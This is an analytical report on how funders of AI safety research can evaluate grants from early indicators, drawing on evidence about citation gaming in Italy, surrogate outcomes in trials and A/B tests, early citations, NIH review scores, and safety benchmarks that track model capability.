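How a group responds to knowing which indicators count depends on what motivates it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a principal and agent with the same objective do best with no performance reward. Many people who work on AI risk took the job because they worry about it, so rewarding papers may mainly redirect their effort rather than increase it. But funders can't always tell who shares their aims, and a flat grant gives a careless group no reason to improve. Even a group that fully shares the funder's aims may chase papers because it needs its next grant to stay open.

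Noise makes strong rewards even more expensive, because the agent in the model dislikes risk and wants compensation in proportion to the variance of the pay. In the earlier example, noise made up four-fifths of the variance in the indicator. If a small non-profit's survival depended on such a score, some of its staff might reasonably look for safer jobs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating tasks, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. A funder could pay one group for each working tool and give another a flat grant to advise labs. But the labs may want advice from the people who built the tool.

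### Self-citation in Italy

In 2010, Italy passed a reform that made national accreditation compulsory for anyone seeking a post as associate or full professor. In the sciences, candidates normally had to pass two of three thresholds, for articles, citations and the h-index. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The initial thresholds were the medians for people already in the post. Self-citations counted, so researchers could raise two of their three scores by citing themselves.

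*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) looked for gaming in national totals, because researchers can also trade citations with colleagues, which is hard to detect in individual records. It measured each country's "inwardness", the share of its citations that come from within the country, for the 11 countries of the G10 group. Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, close to the group average of 1.2. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, against an average of 4.0, and Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields. International collaboration can raise inwardness without any gaming, but Italy's collaboration showed no unusual growth. Baccini and colleagues concluded that strategic citation had become widespread.

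D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, disagreed. Using a list of about 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists, they found that the typical Italian on it had a self-citation ratio similar to the typical German, French or Japanese scientist's. Still, 2.1% of the Italians cited themselves more than everyone else cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in the five other countries they examined. The list is also poorly suited to detecting gaming, because scientists this widely cited would have had little trouble reaching a median.

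Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, objected to the inwardness measure. If an Italian and an American write a paper together, any later American citation of it counts as an Italian self-citation. The measure also covers the humanities, where the accreditation rules didn't use citations. The researchers instead followed 15,037 Italian professors from 2008 to 2017 and counted only the professors' citations of their own work. After adjusting for factors such as how many earlier papers each professor could cite, they found that self-citations per paper rose by 9.5% after 2012.

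| Position after the first accreditation round | Rise in self-citation rate |
|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor, not accredited | 15.0% |
| Full professor | 9.9% |
| Assistant professor, accredited | 4.2% |
| Associate professor, accredited | 3.3% |

Self-citation rose most among professors who still needed accreditation, as we would expect if they were gaming the indicator. But these professors had cited themselves less than the others beforehand, which may have contributed to their lack of accreditation, so some of the rise could be a return to normal. Full professors also complicate the gaming explanation because they had no promotion to gain, although they did have to pass thresholds to sit on the accreditation committees. Abramo and colleagues also cannot tell how much of the rise is gaming and how much is professors taking more care to credit their own relevant work.

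Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, examined the same question in 50 countries. They acknowledged that the earlier method had inflated the figures for recent years, because self-citations tend to arrive sooner than other citations and recent papers had had less time to collect either. When they used the same citation window for every year, self-citation rates fell in most countries. Italy was still the only G10 country with an unusual trend, even when they counted only authors citing themselves. Eleven other countries also had unusual trends, including Russia, Indonesia and Malaysia, and all 12 had policies that rewarded publications or citations. However, Baccini and Petrovich identified the unusual countries before tracing their policies, which makes a matching explanation easier to find.

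Given these studies, the Italian rules probably increased self-citation, though likely by less than the inwardness figures suggest. A professor who used to cite 10 of their own papers would now cite about 11. If everyone did this, the thresholds would rise and the ranking would stay the same. But before adjustment for other factors, 41% of professors showed no increase, so the change may have put some honest researchers at a disadvantage. Uneven gaming acts like extra noise, so if it added a second source of noise to the earlier example, also with a standard deviation of 2 and unrelated to value, a score of 3 would be worth 0.33 instead of 0.6.

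The rules may still have done more good than harm. Abramo and colleagues point to a sharp fall in the promotion of unproductive scholars after the reform. In Romania, though, paying authors for articles in indexed journals raised the country's output but not its impact, according to a study that Baccini and Petrovich cite.

All this evidence comes from universities, and only some of it carries over to AI safety grants. Citing yourself takes almost no effort, but a group needs a lab's cooperation to get its tool adopted. Italy's first accreditation round drew 59,148 applications, too many for anyone to read closely, while a funder with a few dozen grantees can look at what each one produced. But the professors in Abramo and colleagues' study had permanent jobs and risked only a promotion, while a research group that loses its main grant may have to close. A group may also look successful without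 gaming anything, for example if it reports progress on a safety benchmark that mostly tracks general capability.

### Remedies and their costs

The narrowest remedy is to exclude self-citations from the indicator, which D'Antuono and Ciavarella advise evaluators to do, especially when assessing junior researchers. Abramo and colleagues reply that this would discard ten legitimate citations for every one that might not be, and would penalise people with long records in a specialised field. AI safety has many such people, and they have few others to cite because the field is small.

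A funder could instead keep its indicators secret. Grantees then can't tailor their work precisely to the indicators, but they also can't learn from them what the funder wants, and those with friends at the funder will know more than the rest. The strongest objection to secrecy is that grantees will guess. They can see which groups got money and read the published reasons, and if influential papers are among those reasons, they will write papers that look influential. Secrecy may therefore lead to just as much gaming, based on indicators the funder didn't choose. However, a group unsure which of ten things counts will probably spread its effort more evenly than a group that knows. A reasonable compromise is to publish the aims and the kinds of evidence that count, but no formula. If the funder agrees specific targets with a grantee, it can estimate the probability of meeting each one and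 give little credit for the easy ones.

Using several indicators reduces ordinary noise. If the funder averages four, each with independent noise of standard deviation 2, an average score of 3 above the mean implies an expected true value 1.5 above the mean, compared with 0.6 for the same score on one indicator. But errors that the indicators share, such as those caused by a group's talent for publicity, don't average out. Baccini and colleagues argue that Italy shows the limits of this approach against gaming, since strategic citation appeared despite three indicators and a committee of experts. Italy was a weak test, though, because strategic citation raised two of the three indicators. Papers, adoption by labs and the opinions of former collaborators would be harder to inflate all at once. Each extra indicator adds reporting work, which burdens small groups most.

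Changing the indicators every year or two makes them harder for grantees to target, but it also prevents the funder from comparing new grants with old ones. A group halfway through a three-year project might find that the work it promised no longer counts.

Random audits let the funder keep simple indicators for most grants and examine a few closely, for example by rerunning experiments or asking a lab's engineers how they use a tool. Suppose gaming the indicators is worth $50,000 to a group, which loses a $500,000 renewal if caught. If audits always uncover gaming, auditing just over 10% of grants makes the expected loss exceed the gain. If they uncover it half the time, the funder needs to audit just over 20%. For a funder with 40 grants, that means about nine audits a year, or 18 weeks of work at two weeks each. Audits also show how well the indicators match a closer judgement, and so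 how much to discount them. They do much less to deter the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because a group that writes papers instead of advising labs has broken no rule.

Indicators are harder to fake when they require a third party to give something up. A lab that assigns two engineers to maintain a tool for a year gives up other work, whereas a lab that sends a friendly email praising the tool gives up nothing. But labs spend money on what is useful to them. They may support a tool that speeds up product releases and ignore one that exposes a dangerous flaw, so the indicator can favour the wrong work. Third parties can also trade favours, as members of citation clubs do. And if the funder covers the lab's costs to encourage adoption, the lab's commitment no longer shows that it values the tool, which is another example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

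Finally, the funder can judge the work itself, by reading the papers and trying the tool. Only this remedy lets the funder directly value work for which nobody has an indicator. It takes expert time, which is scarce when grant budgets are growing as fast as they are in AI safety. Grantees can also learn what the judges like and aim for that instead. Italy adopted its thresholds partly because earlier academic competitions, in which committees had more discretion, had a reputation for favouritism. Abramo and colleagues add that citation measures predict the long-term scholarly impact of papers better than peer review does, although scholarly impact may be a poor guide to any effect on AI risk. Judges who see the indicators may also defer to them. Baccini and colleagues warn that systems meant to combine numbers with expert opinion can end up relying mostly on the numbers.

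A funder with little expert time would probably do best to spend it on the few grants with extreme scores and a random sample of the rest. Confusing a fluke with a real success does the most harm when scores are extreme, and the random sample gives the other grantees some reason to keep doing work that no indicator measures.

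## Tests of early measures against known long-run outcomes

Researchers in other fields have tested how well early results predict long-run ones. They take a trial that has already run for years, predict its long-run results from the early ones alone, and check the prediction against what happened. Nobody can compare early signs from AI safety grants with the change in risk that followed in this way.

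### Job training in California

In the late 1980s, California tested a programme called GAIN, which helped welfare recipients find work. Access was assigned at random, and researchers later tracked everyone's employment for nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the 36 quarters.

Athey and colleagues used this trial to test their surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a prediction of the final outcome. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and used the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predict employment over nine years. They then applied this relationship to Riverside's early results. The table compares the index with the simpler approach of assuming that the early effect will last.

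| Quarters of data used | Early effect, assumed to last (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. The early effect was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefits faded. The index also gave a more precise estimate than waiting nine years would, since it leaves out random variation in later employment unrelated to the programme. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard errors, although their detailed results show a larger fall, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

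The test was easier than the problem a research funder faces. The outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so about 30% of the total effect had already happened by the end of the sixth. A funder who has counted a group's first papers may not have observed any of the grant's effect on AI risk. Someone who stopped after two quarters would also have estimated only half the true effect, and would have had no long-run results to show that this was too early.

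Athey and colleagues also used those results to check their assumptions. Among Riverside residents with the same six-quarter record and background, being in the programme made almost no further difference to long-run employment, as the method requires. But the counties weren't fully comparable. Employment over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere. This had little effect on the estimate, probably because a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when you compare them.

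The estimate of 6.1 points was about right, but it assumed that the early measures captured the programme's whole effect. Without that assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so they couldn't have shown on their own that the programme helped. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of early measures that have matched long-run results in several studies.

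### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a similar test on nine randomized trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, and the final outcomes came 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, they used the control group to learn how early outcomes predict later ones. They then predicted the later outcomes of everyone in the trial and compared the predicted effect with the real one.

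The predictions were too low, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome with the method Bernard and colleagues designed for the purpose. The average true effect was 0.105, so the index captured only about half of it. Its standard errors were also only 52% as large as those from the real long-run results, which makes the shortfall more dangerous because the narrower confidence intervals can wrongly rule out the true effect. For example, if a trial measured an effect of 0.105 with a standard error of 0.03, a typical index would give 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.09, which excludes 0.105.

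The models that predicted outcomes accurately were about as biased as those that didn't, even though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in the control groups ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. A model can predict an outcome accurately using things the treatment doesn't change. For example, a funder might predict very well which research groups frontier labs will listen to by looking at how famous their founders are, but would learn nothing from this about what a grant adds.

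Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortfall. The first is that the early measures missed some of the ways the treatments worked. Deworming, for example, might raise later income through schooling, which surveys recorded, but also through social and emotional skills, which they didn't record. The second is that the models' predictions clustered too closely around the average. This explanation seems less convincing, because any prediction from incomplete information varies less than the outcome itself, and that alone needn't distort the difference between two groups.

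Adding background characteristics should have reduced the average shortfall, but it increased it from 0.05 to 0.064. A trial of school subsidies in Colombia suggests why. Wealthier children are more likely both to finish high school and to go to university, so a model that ignores wealth overestimates how much finishing high school increases university attendance. That error raises the estimate and can cancel part of the shortfall. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on two errors to offset each other.

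The nine trials may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when the early results are strong and look likely to last, and lasting effects are easier to predict.

### Heart drugs and cancer drugs

Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps blood properly. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

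The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this by counting deaths. Researchers gave 755 patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 a placebo. They stopped after following patients for an average of 10 months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's overall risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times its risk of death from an abnormal rhythm. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended early in 1992, also because of excess deaths.

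The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so counting the beats more accurately, or in more patients, would only have made doctors more confident in drugs that were killing people. However, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. Data on possible harms were more useful here than more data on the intended benefit.

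*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Evidence that a surrogate failed in one group may be no better a guide to other groups than evidence that it worked.

CAST is famous partly because its result was so surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how often surrogates mislead. Cancer drugs give a better idea. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs based on surrogates such as tumour shrinkage, on condition that the manufacturer later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

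*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), after more than five years 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, yet 63% had become regular approvals. Manufacturers had withdrawn another 22%, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. At least a fifth of the 46 therefore gained regular approval without confirmation that patients benefited.

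The success rate of confirmatory trials depends on what counts as a benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed a significant effect on survival. Of the 98 trials that could be scored on a broader European scale of clinical benefit, 46 rated high.

Many of the remaining drugs are unproven rather than useless. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* cites a finding that nearly half the uses granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Manufacturers have less reason to finish these trials quickly once a drug is on sale.

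*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes a much stricter standard for trusting a surrogate, set by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. The institute checks whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival or quality of life more. It considers the surrogate highly reliable only if the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between these effects lies entirely above 0.85. Meeting that standard would take about 85 trials by the usual formula, even with an observed correlation of 0.9.

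### Past experiments at technology companies

Technology companies run enough experiments to make comparisons on this scale. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 79% of Netflix's two-month results were not statistically significant. A rule that always answered "no clear effect" would therefore have been right about 79% of the time, which makes the 95% agreement between Netflix's two-week and two-month decisions, mentioned earlier, less impressive than it sounds.

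Of the changes that would have been launched based on the two-week index, 79% showed a significant gain at two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. But the index identified only 65% of the changes that showed a significant gain.

Missing a third of the successes may be acceptable for Netflix, because two-week tests allow up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 53% more to find as many improvements. A research funder gains less from quick results, because it can't repeat a two-year grant every two weeks. A hits-based funder could also lose most of its impact if the third it missed included its biggest successes.

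Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google. They warn that an early measure can look like a good predictor of the later outcome because the two share random noise. If one group happens to contain unusually active users, both measures will be high even if the change being tested did nothing. In a simulation, they set the correlation between the two measures at 0.2 for the true effects and 0.7 for the noise, and gave the noise twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation between the measured effects was then about 0.53.

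To allow for noise, Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-run effect:

proxy quality = (correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the proxy).

The best proxy depends on how much data you have. Suppose a funder is comparing several types of grant, and adoption by labs has a true correlation of 0.8 with the long-run effect, while paper counts have a correlation of 0.5. With a few grants of each type, the noise in adoption might have eight times the variance of the true differences between types, and the noise in paper counts might have the same variance as the true differences. The quality of adoption as a proxy is then 0.8/√(1+8), or 0.27, and that of paper counts is 0.5/√(1+1), or 0.35, so the funder should prefer paper counts. With ten times as many grants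 of each type, the noise variance falls to a tenth, and adoption is the better proxy, at 0.60 against 0.48.

Google's data show the same trade-off. One early measure changed significantly in 37% of tests but often disagreed with the long-run outcome. Another agreed with it much better but changed significantly in only 6% of tests. The first measure scored 0.26 for quality and the second 0.17, while the best weighted combination of three measures scored 0.30.

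*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix chose a new proxy for its recommendation tests by comparing candidates on 123 past tests, selected for their similarity to the ones it planned to run. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index built from tests of notifications could be very misleading in tests of ranking. Even within one class of tests, a team might learn that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send users a notification every seven days. This would raise day-7 activity but make it a poor predictor of day-60 activity.

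An effect can also grow or shrink over time. At Pinterest, the effect of notification badges on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%, while some effects of advertising on Pandora, a music service, more than doubled between two months and a year. When researchers tried to estimate the long-term effects of Pandora's advertising without using the experiment, several standard statistical methods gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

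### Running similar tests on research grants

A funder could repeat the California test with an outcome that can be measured sooner than effects on AI risk, such as whether frontier labs are using a grantee's tools five years later. If it had five-year results for four grant programmes, it could use three of them to learn how first-year signs relate to later use, predict the fourth programme's results from its first-year signs, and compare the predictions with the actual results.

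If the funder looked only at groups it had funded, it would be testing whether it can predict adoption. To test whether it can predict a grant's effect, it would also need records for similar groups it turned down. One good result wouldn't be enough either, since the method that did well in Riverside missed about half the effect in the nine development trials. The funder would have to repeat the comparison as programmes ended, and separately for technical and governance grants.

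The choice of which groups to follow would also matter. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually end tests early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so they lack long-run data on the extremes. A funder that mainly follows groups it renewed would know little about how early signs relate to later results in the other groups. Following a small random sample of all applicants for five years would be cheaper than following everyone and more informative than following only the successes.

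Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This works only if the effects that the early measures miss have the same sign as those they capture. A count of papers understates a grant's benefit if it misses the people a group trained, but overstates it if it misses a harmful use of the results. Doubling the estimate would have been about right on average in the nine trials. In CAST, it would have doubled the number of lives doctors expected the drugs to save, when the drugs actually increased deaths.

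## What papers and citations reveal about the later value of research

Databases of scientific papers go back more than a century, so researchers can check whether how a paper fares in its first few years predicts its later influence. This evidence is more relevant to a funder of AI risk research than tests on job training or heart drugs. But many of the records come from biomedicine and physics, and researchers mostly measure influence by citations, which are only distantly related to changes in risk.

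### How well early citations predict later ones

Italy's national research assessment for 2011–2014 had to grade papers that were only a few years old. The agency in charge combined each paper's citation count with a measure of how often researchers cite its journal. Abramo and D'Angelo (2016), in *Refrain from adopting the combination of citation and journal metrics*, tested this approach on more than 79,000 papers that Italian professors published between 2004 and 2006. They calculated the combined score and the citation count alone from citations up to the end of 2008, then compared both with each paper's citations at the end of 2015. They expressed the counts as percentiles among papers from the same year and field.

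Early citations alone had a correlation of 0.50 with later citations. Adding the journal made the prediction worse, lowering the correlation to 0.38. The correlation for early citations alone varied a lot between fields.

| Field | Correlation between early and later citations |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.63 |
| Biology | 0.63 |
| Chemistry | 0.57 |
| Physics | 0.35 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.35 |
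| Industrial and information engineering | 0.25 |

Technical AI safety research is closest to computer science, where a correlation of 0.35 means that early citations account for only about 12% of the variation in later citations. Even that figure overstates how well early citations predict new ones, because the later count includes the early citations.

Abramo and D'Angelo also sorted the papers into five grades, with the top grade for the world's top 10%, and counted a paper as one entry for each professor who wrote it. Early citations gave the same grade as later citations 44% of the time, and the combined score did so 28% of the time. Early citations identified 69% of the entries that eventually earned the top grade, but only 19% of the entries with a top grade in 2008 still had one in 2015. A hits-based funder could therefore use early citations to choose which papers to read, but if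 it treated every paper with an early top grade as a hit, it would be wrong about four times out of five.

The errors seem to be largest for papers that end up with few citations, although Abramo and D'Angelo show this only for two example professors. For a physicist with 40 papers, early citations and the combined score both worked well except on papers that ended up in the bottom tenth, where both were far off. For a professor of internal medicine, early citations were almost never off by more than 10%, while the combined score made large errors on little-cited papers. Publication in a well-known journal can raise the combined score of a paper that hardly anyone goes on to cite.

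Over longer periods, early citations are less useful for predicting which successful papers will last. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years, all with at least 10 citations in their first five years. One group of 374 papers received only 7% of its citations in the first two years, and at that point had no more citations than the other papers. Yet about 60% of this group ended up among the most cited tenth of the sample. Even with 10 years of citations, the best forecasting model was off by about 40% on average for these papers.

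*Citations* (Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues, 2016) argues that early citations mostly show that a paper is part of a current discussion, while later ones can show that it has come to stand for an idea. A 2008 paper on superconductors collected 73% of its citations in its first five years, whereas a 1996 essay by the sociologist Bruno Latour began to attract more citations only about a decade later. Much AI safety research concerns the latest models, so its early citations may mainly reflect how many other people are studying the same models.

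### Novel work and delayed recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined whether short citation windows disadvantage unusual work. They followed about 1.06 million articles published in 2001 for 14 years. A paper counted as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and it scored higher if those journals had little in common. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

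Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of ending up among the most cited 1% than comparable papers with no new combinations. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. But in the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew. Moderately novel papers showed a significant advantage only after at least nine years.

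The size of this effect depends on whether the score measures novelty. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) compared several such scores with expert assessments from F1000Prime, a service that recommends papers. The results supported a different reference-based score but cast doubt on the one that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan use.

A funder deciding on a renewal usually has even less time than these studies allow. The invented grant's three papers appear after one to two years, so none will have more than about a year of citations when the grant ends. Abramo and D'Angelo note that earlier researchers recommended adding journal metrics only for papers this young. But highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of average citations per article) 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.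 Using journal metrics to make up for missing citations could therefore penalise novel work a second time.

Some papers wait much longer for recognition. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied 22 million papers to see how common these "sleeping beauties" are. Their measure starts with a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they take the gap between the line and the actual citations, and divide it by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum of these values is the paper's "beauty coefficient":

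B = Σ (citations on the line − actual citations) / max(1, actual citations).

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and then 20 in year 10. The line rises by two citations a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. A paper that rises steadily to 20 citations a year has a B of 0.

Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties (papers recognized long after publication) and other papers. Most papers scored low on delayed recognition, but scores ranged continuously up to extreme cases. Many of the sleeping beauties became highly influential more than 50 years after publication. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, an origin of principal component analysis, a statistical method, took more than a century to do so.

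Despite these cases, a lack of citations is not a good sign. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the chance of a later revival falls rapidly with time for papers with almost no citations. Research that goes unnoticed for decades is also of little use to a funder worried about AI systems that may arrive within years, because a safety method that companies first notice in 2070 may come too late. Delays of four to nine years matter more, since they can outlast a grant and still leave time for the work to be useful.

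### What review scores predicted about 137,215 grants

A funder can ask experts to judge a proposal before making the grant, instead of waiting for citations. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of reviewers to rank applications, and gives each one a percentile score, where lower is better.

Li and Agha (2015), reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, tested these scores on 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants and institution. The table shows what they expected from a grant whose score was one standard deviation (about 10 percentile points) worse.

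| Outcome | Change with a worse score |
|---|---|
| Papers within five years | −7% |
| Citations to those papers | −15% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | −19% |
| Papers among the most cited 0.1% | −22% |
| Patents that acknowledge the grant or cite its papers | −14% |

The reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show. Without the adjustments for those records, the difference in citations was only slightly larger, at 20%.

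The scores were most useful among the best-scored grants. A grant near the zero percentile, the best score, produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% by citations than one near the 10th percentile, which doubled the average number. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. The scores didn't help screen out papers that few people would cite.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They analysed only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. In a random pair of these grants, one with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score explained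 about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of that standard deviation. A difference that size is clear across 100,000 grants, but it is almost no help in predicting which of two particular grants will do better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* interprets the results similarly, noting that the scores carry some information for the best 2% of applications and almost none between the 2nd and 20th percentiles.

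Neither study can show how well reviewers reject bad applications, because both include only grants that NIH funded. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) adds that the few funded applications with worse scores are not typical of others with similar scores, and that NIH staff may have negotiated changes to fix the problems reviewers found. Lindner and Nakamura work for the NIH centre that runs peer review, but their objections are reasonable.

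The NIH results suggest that a fund that scores applications, such as ARM Fund, should give little weight to small differences in score near the approval threshold. The fund would therefore lose little by using a lottery to choose among borderline applications. Fang and colleagues recommend that NIH consider a similar lottery for the top 20% of its applications.

### From citations to medical use

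A few studies have looked beyond academic citations to how papers were later used. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) tried to predict whether a clinical trial or medical guideline would ever cite a paper. They trained a model on 22 features, including the paper's citation rate, its subject, and the subjects of the papers that cited it. They tested it on papers not used in training, using only information from the first two years after publication.

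The model was right for 84% of papers, but always answering "no" would have been right for about 75%, because only about a quarter of papers published in 1995 had a clinical citation by the end of 2014. A better measure is how often the model ranked a paper with a clinical citation above one without, which was about 80% of the time using two years of data and 90% using all the data available.

Hutchins and colleagues also compared their model's predictions with experts' ratings of clinical impact. The model ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time, and the experts 64%. Total citations alone were a poor guide. About half of papers with between 30 and 100 citations had a clinical citation, as did about 15% of papers with only eight citations. Many of those eight-citation papers were about human diseases and treatments, so a paper's subject mattered as well as its citation count.

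Nelson, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research*, found the same pattern in a database of 43.3 million medical papers. Citations alone correctly ranked about 76% of pairs of papers for use in patents and 77% for use in guidelines or policy documents. A model that also used titles, abstracts and details such as the journal and authors reached about 92% for both. It did almost as well when they trained it on papers up to 2013 and tested it on later ones.

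As in the development trials, accurate predictions of outcomes don't show what a grant adds. A clinical citation is also only a step towards better health, because many trials fail.

AI risk research has no such check. Medical databases label trials and guidelines, so Hutchins and colleagues could count citations in millions of papers automatically. Larger databases now exist. *Funding the Frontier* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses one that links 7 million grants to papers, patents, policy documents, clinical trials and news. But none of those categories shows whether a frontier lab used a paper to change how it tests or trains a model. Labs can also use a method without citing anyone. A funder would have to collect examples of such use before repeating the medical test.

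### When better safety scores reflect more capable models

Technical AI safety papers often report higher scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. These scores seem closer to the final outcome than citations do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often the scores rise simply because models become more capable.

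They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They used principal component analysis, the method from Pearson's neglected paper, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score.

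For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
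| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | It resists computer-generated text designed to bypass its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
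| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. A group with a grant to make AI more truthful could so report better TruthfulQA scores every year just by switching to the newest model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents capability gains as safety progress. They name grant applications as one cause, because applicants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

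The simplest remedy is to compare the same model with and without the group's method. Ren and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because researchers have dropped similar precautions in the past. They prefer measures that exclude capability by design. Their example is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 90% each time, and another answers 60% correctly, with a stated confidence of 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a common measure, the Brier score, includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more capable model seems better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with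 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

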